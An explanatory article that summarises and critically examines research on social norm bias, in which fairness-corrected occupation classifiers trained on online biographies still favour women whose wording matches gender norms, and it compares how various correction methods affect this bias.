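# Social norm bias: Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai on what fairness-aware algorithms leave uncorrected

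## What problem did the paper see in classifiers that had been made fair?

Engineers often adjust classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories, so that some statistic of their decisions, such as the error rate, is equal across groups. This requirement is called group fairness, and a learning method modified to improve on it is a fairness-aware algorithm. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai (2021) argue that a classifier can meet the requirement exactly and still favour some women over others because of how their biographies are worded. They call this social norm bias (SNoB), a kind of algorithmic discrimination within a group rather than between groups. They tested software that predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. In occupations where most members are men, women whose biographies read more like the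 men's tend to get higher scores. In occupations where most members are women, higher scores tend to go to women whose biographies read more like other women's.

Cheng gave a spotlight talk, *SNoB* (2021), in a workshop on data creation, privacy and bias at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. Another version from the same conference is titled *Are You Man Enough?* and uses the term "societal norm bias". The preprint followed in August. The peer-reviewed article, *Social norm bias* (2023), was published online in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* on 23 January 2023 and in print in the September 2023 issue.

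Myra Cheng worked on the paper while at Caltech and Microsoft Research, and is now a PhD candidate in computer science at Stanford, according to Cheng's own page. Maria De-Arteaga was at the University of Texas at Austin and has since moved to Esade, a business school in Barcelona, which announced the appointment as associate professor for the 2025–26 academic year. Lester Mackey is at Microsoft Research New England, where Adam Tauman Kalai also worked until moving to OpenAI in 2023. De-Arteaga and Kalai had also worked on the 2019 study that supplied the paper's data, and the paper's argument is hard to understand without it.

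### Predicting an occupation from a biography

Some professional networks list a person's job title in a separate field. Personal websites often don't, so recruiters read them to work out what each candidate does. Occupation classification automates this reading, and the result can help decide who sees a job advertisement or whom a recruiter contacts. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) count it among the simplest tasks in automated recruiting, but they found that its errors still differ by gender.

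To study the task, they built a dataset known as Bias in Bios. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with two capitalised words (probably a name) followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's classification of occupations. They kept the twenty-eight most frequent occupations, merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor, and removed duplicates. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in English. The number per occupation varies widely, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers.

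The opening sentence of each biography states the person's job, which is the correct answer, and the classifier sees only the text after it. The authors illustrate this with an invented nurse called Nancy Lee. The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest of her biography, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and some years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

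The researchers labelled each subject's gender using the pronouns in the biography. People usually write these biographies in the third person, so nearly every one contains "she" or "he". The researchers think the pronouns probably reflect how subjects describe themselves, though they can't be sure who wrote any given text. They also concede that a binary label erases people who fit neither category.

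One obvious remedy for gender bias is to hide gender from the classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ran their experiments twice, once with the full text and once after deleting the subject's first name and eleven words (the gendered pronouns, "mr", "mrs" and "ms"). Cheng and colleagues trained their occupation classifiers only on text with these deletions, and also removed "ph" and "dr".

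### The gap between women and men

For a given occupation, the true positive rate among women is the share of its real female members whom the classifier recognises as members. The true positive rate gap is that share minus the same share among men:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_c = P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c,\ \text{she}) - P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c,\ \text{he})$$

Here $Y$ is the person's real occupation, $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction and $c$ is the occupation in question.

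When the smaller group in an occupation also has the lower true positive rate, its share is smaller still among the people the classifier recognises. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the 2019 test data. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur in the full text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men, so a recruiter working from its output would have a pool of surgeons in which 11.6% are women. In general, the ratio of women to men among the people recognised equals the original ratio multiplied by women's true positive rate divided by men's, which is about 0.77 here.

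The smaller group usually had the lower rate. Across the twenty-eight occupations, the gap for women rose with the share of women in the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85 for the same simple classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to the idea in political philosophy that it is wrong to act on the results of a past injustice in a way that makes them worse. They also simulated a pipeline in which each round's candidates are the people the classifier recognised in the previous round, and the imbalances grew over time. The simulation relies on a straight line fitted to the observed gaps, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast for any profession.

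Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps somewhat and hardly changed overall accuracy. But the gap stayed large for some occupations, and its correlation with the occupation's share of women only fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Two classifiers that were more complex gave similar results.

The reason is that the cleaned text still contains plenty of information about gender. The researchers trained a separate model to predict the missing pronoun, using a sample with equal numbers of women and men from each occupation so that occupation alone would not reveal gender. The model was right 65.5% of the time with the simple word representation and 68.2% with a neural network, compared with 50% for random guessing. The words "women", "husband" and "mother" were among those the neural network weighted most heavily. The neural network that predicted occupations also put more weight on "women" after the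 pronouns were removed. Such weights are only a rough guide to what drives a prediction, but they are consistent with the classifier using other words as stand-ins for gender.

Any wording that separates women from men on average will also vary among women. One surgeon's biography mentions a husband or a women's health charity and another's doesn't. The gap averages over all of this, and so does the summary figure that Cheng and colleagues use to describe a classifier as a whole, the root mean square of the gaps:

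$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{Gap}_c^2}$$

where $C$ is the set of occupations. Take three occupations with gaps of −0.20, +0.10 and 0. The plain average is about −0.03, which looks harmless because the first two partly cancel. Squaring removes the signs, and the root mean square comes to $\sqrt{(0.04+0.01+0)/3}$, or about 0.13. Squaring also makes large gaps count for more: three gaps of 0.10 each have the same average size as the gaps in the example, but a root mean square of only 0.10. The figure reaches zero only when women and men have equal true positive rates in every single occupation. This is close to a standard known in the fairness literature as equality of opportunity.

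Suppose a classifier reduces the gap to zero. An occupation has 100 men and 10 women, and the classifier recognises 70 of the men and 7 of the women. Both rates are 70%, so the classifier meets this standard of fairness, whichever seven women it recognises. If they are the seven whose biographies read most like the men's, the other three lose out because of how their biographies are worded. Cheng and colleagues set out to measure this problem. They train a second model, the norm scorer, to predict the pronoun from the remaining words, and they check whether its scores correlate with the occupation classifier's scores among women alone.

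Engineers can intervene at three stages to close the gap. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting it so that women and men count equally within each occupation. In-processing changes the training process, for instance by adding a penalty when predictions depend on gender. Post-processing keeps the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, often by giving women and men different cut-off scores. The three methods differ considerably in how much social norm bias they leave, and post-processing removes none of it.

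### Norms and stereotypes

Group fairness treats a woman only as a member of a category. Cheng and colleagues object that a single "gender" label combines several things. Gender identity is a person's own felt or intended gender. Gender expression is how a person presents their gender in public, and other people perceive the person's gender through it. Gender norms, in a definition taken from earlier work, are "the standards and expectations to which women and men generally conform", and they extend to personality, behaviour, appearance and choice of occupation. Two women may share an identity and a pronoun but differ widely in expression, with one close to the norms for women and the other far from them. The paper is about discrimination based on how closely a person's expression matches the norms.

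A stereotype is narrower than a norm. In social psychology, a descriptive stereotype is an attribute that people believe to be characteristic of a group, such as warmth in women. The paper's example of a norm that isn't a stereotype is attending a women's college. Mentioning this in a biography works as a proxy for gender because women attend these colleges, regardless of what anyone believes women are like. Fraternity membership is a similar proxy for men.

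A list of stereotyped adjectives would miss the name of a women's college, whereas a model that learns from the biographies will pick up any wording that tends to go with "she" or with "he", stereotyped or not. If the classifier gives a graduate of such a college a lower score because her biography mentions it, she is worse off than a colleague with the same career who studied elsewhere, even if no stereotype is involved.

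### Why the authors expected harm

Psychologists described the human version of this pattern long before anyone looked for it in software. Cheng and colleagues rely mainly on Madeline Heilman, whose work from 2001 and 2012 attributes bias against women at work to a perceived "lack of fit" between what women are like and what a job requires. Women's careers suffer when people associate the job with men. On this account, the penalty should vary among women, depending on how strongly each one fits the stereotype of women.

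Juan Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin found something similar in a 2009 study of recommendation letters for academic posts. The letters described women as more communal (helpful, kind) and less agentic (assertive, ambitious) than men, and this description counted against them. This is the closer parallel because a biography is also a short professional text whose writer chooses which qualities to emphasize. Cheng and colleagues also cite differences in how women and men with similar experience write their résumés, and in Wikipedia biographies, which say more about romance and family when the subject is a woman.

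All of this research concerns human writers and human judges. It gives reason to suspect that a classifier trained on such texts will reproduce the pattern, and to care if it does, but it can't show that any classifier does so. The authors' own results include more direct evidence. In *Algorithms for Hiring*, De-Arteaga's former business school, Texas McCombs, reports that the algorithm they studied associated the word "empowerment" with women and was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they used the word.

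Cheng and colleagues distinguish two possible harms. Representational harm occurs when people are not recognised as members of their occupation. They mention complaints on Twitter that Google's search results had labelled famous women scientists as teachers while labelling their male peers correctly. Such errors misrepresent who does science, even if nobody loses a job. Allocational harm is the loss of an opportunity, as when a surgeon never hears of a post because the software that chose who received the advertisement didn't classify her as a surgeon. With social norm bias, both harms fall most heavily on people in male-dominated occupations whose expression is more feminine, and comparing the averages for women and men would not reveal these harms.

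## How is social norm bias measured, and does the measure capture gender norms?

Every biography in the dataset has a pronoun, but nobody has labelled how closely each one follows the norms for women or for men, so Cheng and colleagues had to construct that label. They relied on the norm scorer, the model that guesses a biography's pronoun from its other words. They didn't use human ratings of how masculine or feminine each word is because the existing lists cover only a few hundred words, while the biographies contain tens of thousands, and it isn't obvious how to combine word ratings into a score for a whole text.

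### The norm scorer

The norm scorer works with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The researchers average the embeddings of all the words in a biography $x$, which gives one list of numbers, $v(x)$. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

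$$G(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W \cdot v(x) + b)}}$$

Here $W$ is the list of coefficients, $b$ is a constant and $G(x)$ is the estimated probability that the pronoun was "she". This probability serves as a femininity score. A woman's biography is worded much like other women's if it scores 0.9 and much like a man's if it scores 0.2.

The scorer picks the right pronoun 68% of the time. Some of its errors are useful, because a woman misclassified as a man may be the kind of person the paper is about. Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because the biography may mix masculine and feminine wording or contain little of either.

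Most surgeons are men, so without a correction the scorer would learn that surgical vocabulary goes with "he", and its score would partly measure how much a biography sounds like a surgeon's. Among female surgeons, that score would then correlate negatively with the surgeon classifier's score almost automatically. To prevent this, the researchers give each biography in an occupation $c$ a weight during training:

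$$\alpha_x = \begin{cases} |H_c| \,/\, \max(|S_c|, |H_c|) & \text{if } x \text{ is a "she" biography} \\ |S_c| \,/\, \max(|S_c|, |H_c|) & \text{if } x \text{ is a "he" biography} \end{cases}$$

$|S_c|$ and $|H_c|$ are the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in the occupation. With 80 "he" biographies and 20 "she" biographies, each "she" biography gets a weight of 80/80 = 1 and each "he" biography gets 20/80 = 0.25. Each group's weights then total 20, so knowing the occupation no longer helps to guess the pronoun. The weighting also reduces the influence of occupations with a large gender imbalance. This occupation has a total weight of 40, while one with 50 women and 50 men has a total weight of 100, so the scorer learns disproportionately from occupations where both genders are common.

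### Comparing women within one occupation

The comparison with the occupation classifier's scores includes only women who are really in the occupation. It excludes men because women and men differ on average, and including both would mix the gap between the groups into a within-group measure.

The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which Cheng and colleagues write as $r_c$. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). They chose it over Pearson's correlation because that measures only how close the relationship is to a straight line.

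Take five invented surgeons, all women:

| Surgeon | Femininity score | Surgeon score | Femininity rank | Surgeon rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.45 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38. For $n$ people without ties, the formula gives

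$$r_c = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.9$$

where $d$ is the difference between a person's two ranks. The negative sign means that the classifier tends to give higher scores to women whose biographies read more like men's. A positive sign would mean that it favours women whose biographies read more like other women's. Only C and D keep the value from reaching −1. Surgeon A has the most feminine biography and is the last of the five whom the classifier would recognise, wherever the cut-off lies.

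But $r_c$ depends only on order, so it can be far from zero even when no one is misclassified. If the five surgeon scores rose in order from 0.95 for A to 0.99 for E, $r_c$ would be −1, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would classify all five women as surgeons. The order would still matter to a recruiter who sorts candidates by score and reads only the top of the list.

### The pattern across occupations

Each classifier now has twenty-eight values of $r_c$, one per occupation. To summarise them, Cheng and colleagues compute a second rank correlation, $\rho$, between $r_c$ and the share of women in the occupation:

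$$p_c = \frac{|S_c|}{|S_c| + |H_c|}, \qquad \rho = \text{Spearman}(p_c, r_c) \text{ over all occupations}$$

A positive $\rho$ means that $r_c$ tends to rise with the share of women. The researchers report a pattern in which $r_c$ is negative in male-dominated occupations and positive in female-dominated ones.

Anyone using $\rho$ should also look at the individual values of $r_c$, which the researchers plot, because the sign of $\rho$ doesn't establish the whole pattern. If $r_c$ rose steadily from −0.6 in the most male-dominated occupation to −0.1 in the most female-dominated one, $\rho$ would be 1, although the classifier would favour masculine wording in every occupation. If $r_c$ were large in many occupations but unrelated to their share of women, $\rho$ would be near zero despite plenty of social norm bias.

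A more serious problem is that $\rho$ measures only how consistently $r_c$ rises with the share of women, so it can't measure how much harm the pattern does. If $r_c$ ran from −0.02 to 0.02 and rose with every increase in the share of women, $\rho$ would be 1, the highest possible value, even though femininity would have almost nothing to do with anyone's score.

*Are You Man Enough?* summarised the occupations with a covariance instead, because a correlation "does not capture the range of the values". A covariance grows when the $r_c$ values spread further apart. The covariances in that version, which calculated $r_c$ with Pearson's formula, ranged from 0.014 to 0.046 depending on the classifier.

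Those covariances are hard to interpret directly, but they set a lower limit on the spread of $r_c$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and shares between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. A covariance of 0.046 therefore requires $r_c$ to have a standard deviation of at least about 0.09 across occupations. The smallest covariance, 0.014, requires nearly 0.03, which is more than values between −0.02 and 0.02 could produce. So the invented case doesn't describe the classifiers the researchers tested, though it could describe some other system.

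The switch to $\rho$ lost information. Without fairness correction, a classifier based on word counts has a $\rho$ of 0.80 and one based on averaged embeddings has 0.85, which makes them look nearly alike. Their covariances in the earlier version were 0.023 and 0.046, so the pattern was twice as steep for the embedding classifier.

Some measured values of $r_c$ are small. Among 10,677 female professors, Cheng and colleagues found correlations between −0.02 and 0.11, depending on the classifier and the correction applied to it. With that many people, any correlation beyond about 0.025 in either direction is statistically significant at the 1% level, so significance does not show that an effect is large.

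### Do the scores match what people call feminine?

The measure depends on the norm scorer having learned gender norms. To check this, the researchers used a list of 600 words that undergraduates at US universities had rated in a 2004 study, from 1 (most feminine) to 5 (most masculine). Words such as "wife", "husband", "princess" and "prince" had the most extreme ratings.

The scorer has no ratings of its own for single words, so the researchers derived them. For each word they computed the cosine similarity between its embedding $e_w$ and the scorer's coefficients:

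$$\beta_w = \frac{e_w \cdot W}{|e_w|\,|W|}$$

This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In this check, positive weights indicate masculine words, the reverse of the sign convention for $r_c$. The rank correlation between these weights and the students' ratings was 0.68. The scorer's accuracy is also 0.68, by coincidence.

That is good evidence that people would recognise the scorer's general direction as running from feminine to masculine. It is weaker evidence about the scores of actual biographies. The 2004 researchers assembled their list to include gender-related words, and "princess" counts as much in the comparison as a word that appears in thousands of biographies. The check also covers only single words, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate how feminine whole biographies sound.

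Research on résumés gives one reason the difference matters. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms to learn how much information about gender remains in a résumé after someone tries to hide it. Since women and men often have different jobs, the researchers first paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and work experience within two years of each other.

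The researchers measured how well a model could tell women's résumés from men's using AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.85 on the matched résumés. After the researchers removed names, email addresses, words such as "waitress" and "salesman", and hobbies, it still reached 0.75. A neural network that can also use the order and structure of the text reached 0.80. In a later version of the study, they could hide gender completely from a screening model only by removing so much text that the model became useless.

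Parasurama and Sedoc also tried embeddings from which other researchers, including Kalai, had removed the "gender direction", the axis that separates masculine from feminine words. The AUROC for predicting gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. To find out why, they estimated how much each word contributed to the gender predictions and compared this with the word's position along the gender direction. The position explained 3.8% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.19. They concluded that what predicts gender goes far beyond what is "gendered" in the masculine or feminine sense. The later version of the study omits this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the finding that gender is hard to hide.

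In *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, an interview from Emory Goizueta Business School, Parasurama says that an algorithm would probably treat the word "married", for example, as feminine in most contexts, but that in the résumés it was more associated with men. References to parenthood were among the strongest signs of a male applicant. Parasurama's explanation is that employers tend to think better of fathers and worse of mothers, so men can mention their children more easily.

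The correlation of 0.68, when squared, corresponds to about 46% of the variation in ranks, twelve times the figure for résumés, where the correlation was 0.19. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared their scorer's direction with human ratings, on a list that included many words with obvious gender associations. Parasurama and Sedoc compared the contributions of words in real résumés with a direction derived from embeddings, and used no human ratings. A scorer can rank "wife" and "husband" as students would and still get most of its information from words that nobody would call masculine or feminine.

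How much this matters depends on what counts as a norm. Cheng and colleagues count any wording that tends to go with one pronoun. By that definition, if "married" goes with "he" in some set of texts, it is a masculine norm there, and the résumé study doesn't count against the measure. The study does weaken the measure's link to the psychological research that motivated the paper, because that research concerns how people perceive women who seem feminine to them. The norm scorer measures how much a woman's biography resembles other women's biographies, and human readers would probably notice only part of that resemblance.

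### Words that belong to the job

Some gendered words are also good evidence of a person's occupation. The norm scorer treats "computer" as weakly masculine, with a weight of 0.124, but the word is also legitimately useful for identifying software engineers. If women who write about computers get higher scores as software engineers, $r_c$ will be negative even if nothing unfair has happened.

Giving women and men equal weight within each occupation doesn't fully solve this problem. Male and female surgeons may have different specialties, for example, and the scorer can still learn the words that distinguish those specialties. The researchers therefore built a second set of norm scorers, one for each occupation, that use only words unrelated to that occupation.

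They identified those words by comparing how often women in the occupation use each word with how often women in general do, and then doing the same for men. A word counts as related to the occupation if both differences are significant at a 99% threshold in a chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Separating women and men matters because most surgeons are men, so surgeons' biographies probably mention "wife" more often than average. If surgeons were compared with everyone else in a single test, "wife" would then be wrongly counted as a surgical term.

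The procedure kept about 40% of the words as unrelated to the occupation. It deliberately removes too much, including many words with no obvious connection to the job. It can also miss a technical term that is unusually common only among female surgeons, because both differences have to be significant for the procedure to remove a word.

The restricted scorers predicted the pronoun correctly 61% of the time on average, and their weights had an average correlation of 0.58 with the students' ratings. So a good part of the gender information remains without the vocabulary of the job. But the pattern across occupations was weaker with these scorers, as $\rho$ fell for every classifier, to around zero for those built on BERT, a neural language model.

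The association may have fallen because part of it came from legitimate job vocabulary, in which case the main measure overstates social norm bias. Or the restricted scorers, which have less text to work with, may be too noisy to detect all of the bias. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the trends remain similar. This is true for the classifiers based on word counts and, with one exception, for those based on averaged embeddings. For BERT, the check leaves little evidence of a pattern that doesn't depend on job vocabulary.

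Women whose biographies read more like men's may also differ in seniority or in how much they write about their work, so even a perfect list of unrelated words wouldn't show that feminine wording causes lower scores. A direct test would be to change the wording of a biography, keep its professional content and check whether the score changes.

The researchers examine the weights of individual words. In the simpler classifiers, adding a word with a negative weight for "surgeon" to a biography lowers its surgeon score. If the same word has a large weight in the norm scorer, it helps to explain the correlation. Without social norm bias, no word would matter to both models. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis takes words one at a time and leaves out the joint influence of several words.

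### Other scorers and other norms

The researchers could have built the norm scorer in many other ways. A different set of embeddings or a neural network would rank the same women differently, which would change $r_c$. They reply that they are offering a diagnostic framework, not a unique metric. That is reasonable when the same scorer is used to compare several classifiers. But a single value of $r_c$ is hard to interpret on its own, and a company auditing its own product could pick a scorer that yields a low value.

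The choice may also affect comparisons between classifiers. The scorer and one of the three types of occupation classifier both use averaged word embeddings, so they reduce a biography to the same list of numbers and can pick up the same quirks in it. This might explain part of the steeper pattern for that type of classifier.

Any scorer can learn only the norms in its training data, which here consists of English-language biographies from a few years of web pages. Cheng and colleagues note that ideas of masculinity and femininity change. They didn't examine how gender combines with race or class, so the scorer measures femininity on a single scale for all women.

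The original dataset leaves out people who use neither "she" nor "he". The researchers therefore searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir", and read a sample of 2,000 texts with "they" to find those about one person. Professor was the only occupation with more than twenty such biographies. Among these 21 professors, the correlation between femininity score and professor score was between 0.29 and 0.36, well above the values for female professors, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a group.

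## Which corrections remove social norm bias, and which leave it in place?

The simplest way to close the gap between women and men is to give them different cut-off scores, and this leaves social norm bias exactly as it was. Take the five invented surgeons again, and suppose that the classifier recognises anyone who scores at least 0.6. Only E does, so the women's true positive rate is 0.2. If the same cut-off recognises 60% of male surgeons, the gap is −0.4. An engineer can close it by lowering the women's cut-off to 0.5:

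| Surgeon | Femininity score | Surgeon score | Recognised at 0.6 | Recognised at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.35 | no | no |
| B | 0.7 | 0.45 | no | no |
| C | 0.6 | 0.55 | no | yes |
| D | 0.4 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| E | 0.2 | 0.80 | yes | yes |

The women's rate rises to 0.6, the same as the men's, but the classifier still rejects A and B, whose biographies are the most feminine. Nobody's score has changed, so $r_c$, the correlation between femininity and surgeon scores, is still −0.9. If $r_c$ stays the same in every occupation, $\rho$, which relates $r_c$ to the share of women, also stays the same.

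The same is true of any correction that applies a strictly increasing function $g$ to one group's scores. If $s_i > s_j$, then $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$, and a rank correlation depends only on the order. Cheng and colleagues didn't need an experiment to show that separate cut-offs leave this bias in place, because it follows from the definitions for any data and any norm scorer.

The argument applies only to corrections that preserve order, and some post-processing methods don't. Choosing at random among people near the cut-off would change the order. Accepting people below an upper limit instead of those above a lower one would also change it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats this second method as an extreme form of unfairness within a group.

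Some women can gain even if $r_c$ doesn't change, as C and D do. A cut-off of 0.35 would recognise all five women as surgeons, but it would also misclassify more people who aren't.

De-Arteaga told Texas McCombs that the members of a minority who benefit from a correction "will be those who most adhere to the social norms of the majority". This describes who is recognised after the correction better than who gains from it. E has the most masculine biography and gains nothing, because the classifier already recognised her. C and D gain because they had the next highest scores. If the cut-off then fell to 0.35, A and B would gain. Lowering the cut-off adds women in order of their scores, highest first, so in a male-dominated occupation it tends to add those with the most feminine wording last.

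### Methods that can change the ranking

The other five methods change how the classifier learns, so they can change the order of the women's scores.

Reweighting trains the occupation classifier with the same example weights as the norm scorer, so a surgeon classifier learns as much from the few women as from the many men.

Decoupling trains one classifier on women's biographies and another on men's, and scores each person with the one that matches their pronoun. The women's classifier has no male surgeons in its training data, but it can still learn to favour masculine wording for surgeons if female surgeons use more of it than other women do.

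The reductions method turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems that penalize some errors more than others. It adjusts the penalties each round to steer the classifier away from errors that widen the gap.

Covariance-constrained loss uses people's names instead of gender labels. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, proposed it for cases where gender or race is unavailable or the law restricts its use. Among the members of each occupation $c$, they compute the covariance between the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the person's real occupation and the word embedding $n$ of the person's name:

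$$l_c = \mathbb{E}\left[(p - \mu_p)(n - \mu_n)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \lVert l_c \rVert$$

The $\mu$ terms are averages, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training loss, and $\lambda$, which Cheng and colleagues set to 2, controls the strength of the penalty. If people called Mary get systematically lower surgeon scores than people called John, the covariance is large and so is the penalty. The classifier needs names only during training.

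Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict gender from the classifier's output. The classifier learns to predict occupations while making gender hard for the adversary to predict. This comes close to targeting social norm bias directly, because the norm scorer also predicts gender.

### The results

The table lists the original results for every method except adversarial training. "Word counts", "averaged embeddings" and BERT are the three ways of representing a biography. The last column uses the norm scorers that ignore occupation-related words.

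| Representation | Correction | Accuracy | Gap (root mean square) | $\rho$ | $\rho$, job words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Separate cut-offs | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word counts | Reweighting | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Word counts | Decoupling | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Word counts | Covariance penalty | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Averaged embeddings | Separate cut-offs | 0.97 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
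| Averaged embeddings | Reweighting | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Averaged embeddings | Decoupling | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Averaged embeddings | Reductions | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| BERT | Separate cut-offs | 0.85 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| BERT | Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| BERT | Decoupling | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

Since separate cut-offs don't affect $\rho$, their rows also give the value for a classifier with no correction at all.

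Adversarial training, which a later version of the paper includes, lowers $\rho$ the most, from 0.80 to 0.41 with word counts and from 0.85 to 0.55 with averaged embeddings. But with averaged embeddings it leaves a gap of 0.15 between women and men, the largest of any method with that representation. An engineer who compared methods only by the gap would choose separate cut-offs, which keep all of the social norm bias.

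The reductions method seems to reduce social norm bias, with a gap of 0.035 and a $\rho$ of 0.59, but it improved neither figure with word counts and required too much computation to run with BERT. Its accuracy of 0.88 is also low. For word counts and averaged embeddings, accuracy is the average over twenty-eight classifiers that each answer yes or no for one occupation. Everyone has exactly one occupation, so classifiers that always answered "no" would average 27/28, or 96%. The reductions method gives 12 wrong answers in a hundred, compared with 3 for separate cut-offs. Some of the fall in $\rho$ may come from noisier scores, which correlate less with everything, including femininity.

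Reweighting and decoupling barely lower $\rho$. The stage at which engineers apply a correction doesn't reliably predict how much it lowers $\rho$. Cheng and colleagues conclude that in-processing methods are the most effective, but decoupling is an in-processing method, and with averaged embeddings it lowers $\rho$ less than reweighting, a pre-processing method.

Decoupling and reweighting may reduce social norm bias more than the main column suggests, because halving every $r_c$, for instance, would leave $\rho$ unchanged. The falls in $\rho$ are also larger when job words are removed. Decoupling then takes $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.26 with word counts, and reweighting takes it from 0.60 to 0.32 with averaged embeddings. Neither final value is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, since the threshold with twenty-eight occupations is about 0.37.

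The researchers tested whether each $\rho$ differs from zero, but they gave no uncertainty for the differences between methods. If we treat the occupations as a random sample, a rough 95% interval around a $\rho$ of 0.80 runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Comparisons between methods should be more precise because all the methods use the same occupations. Still, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to rank them, though the larger falls with adversarial training are more credible.

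The table also has no gap for an uncorrected classifier, so we can't tell from it whether each method narrowed the gap, or by how much. Romanov and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They used a simple neural network on the same biographies, with first names and pronouns removed, and found a gap of 0.111 without correction and 0.108 with the covariance penalty at the strength Cheng and colleagues later used. Their classifiers differ from those in the table, where the gap with the same penalty is 0.074. But if the uncorrected gap with word counts was close to 0.11, decoupling hardly narrowed it.

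With BERT, $\rho$ is nearly the same for all three methods, at 0.46 for separate cut-offs and reweighting and 0.48 for decoupling. Decoupling also leaves a gap of 0.22, twice as large as the gap reweighting leaves. The BERT results give no evidence that reweighting or decoupling helps, though with job words removed there was hardly any pattern left to correct.

### Gendered words after a correction

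The weights of individual words give some idea of what a correction changes. Cheng and colleagues compared separate cut-offs with decoupling in the word-count classifiers for the six occupations with the largest gender imbalance: surgeon, software engineer, composer, nurse, dietitian and yoga teacher. They looked for words whose weights had an absolute value above 0.5 in both the occupation classifier and the norm scorer. A word was listed under one method only if its weight there was also more than 0.7 times its weight under the other method.

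The list for separate cut-offs was "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband". For decoupling, it was "girls", "women", "gender", "loves", "mother", "romance", "daughter", "sister" and "female".

The researchers say the listed words have more weight under one method than under the other, but a factor of 0.7 doesn't require that. A word with a weight of 0.8 under one method and 1.0 under the other qualifies for both lists, which explains how "mother" can be on both. The lists do show that decoupling changes which gendered words matter without getting rid of them. "Empowerment", which counted against female surgeons, is another word that affects the score despite having nothing to do with surgical skill.

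Romanov and colleagues found a similar limit in their own method. In text that still contained pronouns, "she" and "her" had large negative weights for "surgeon", while "he" had a positive one. The covariance penalty shrank these weights, but not to zero, even though pronouns are the most obvious gender words in a biography.

Decoupling and separate cut-offs also require a gender for each person before the system can make a decision, which is a problem for people who use neither "she" nor "he". Cheng and colleagues had to run both decoupled classifiers for the 21 professors with nonbinary pronouns. For the same representation, the correlations between femininity and professor scores in this group differed by at most 0.04 between corrections. With so few people, that difference is far too small to show which correction treats them best.

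### Could a correction create new unfairness among women?

If the original ranking is biased, a correction has to change it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, warn about such changes. They examine methods that use gender in training but not when making decisions, which appeal to organisations that are not allowed to treat women and men differently. Reweighting, reductions and adversarial training can all work this way, and the covariance penalty is similar but uses names instead of gender. Because such a method can't use gender when scoring people, it has to raise women's scores by rewarding traits that are more common among women.

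Their first example uses simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. Past employers looked only at work experience, and women averaged five years while men averaged eleven. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then applied a published correction that penalises the association between gender and the classifier's decisions. It nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than twelve years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short, while several long-haired men were hired with less experience.

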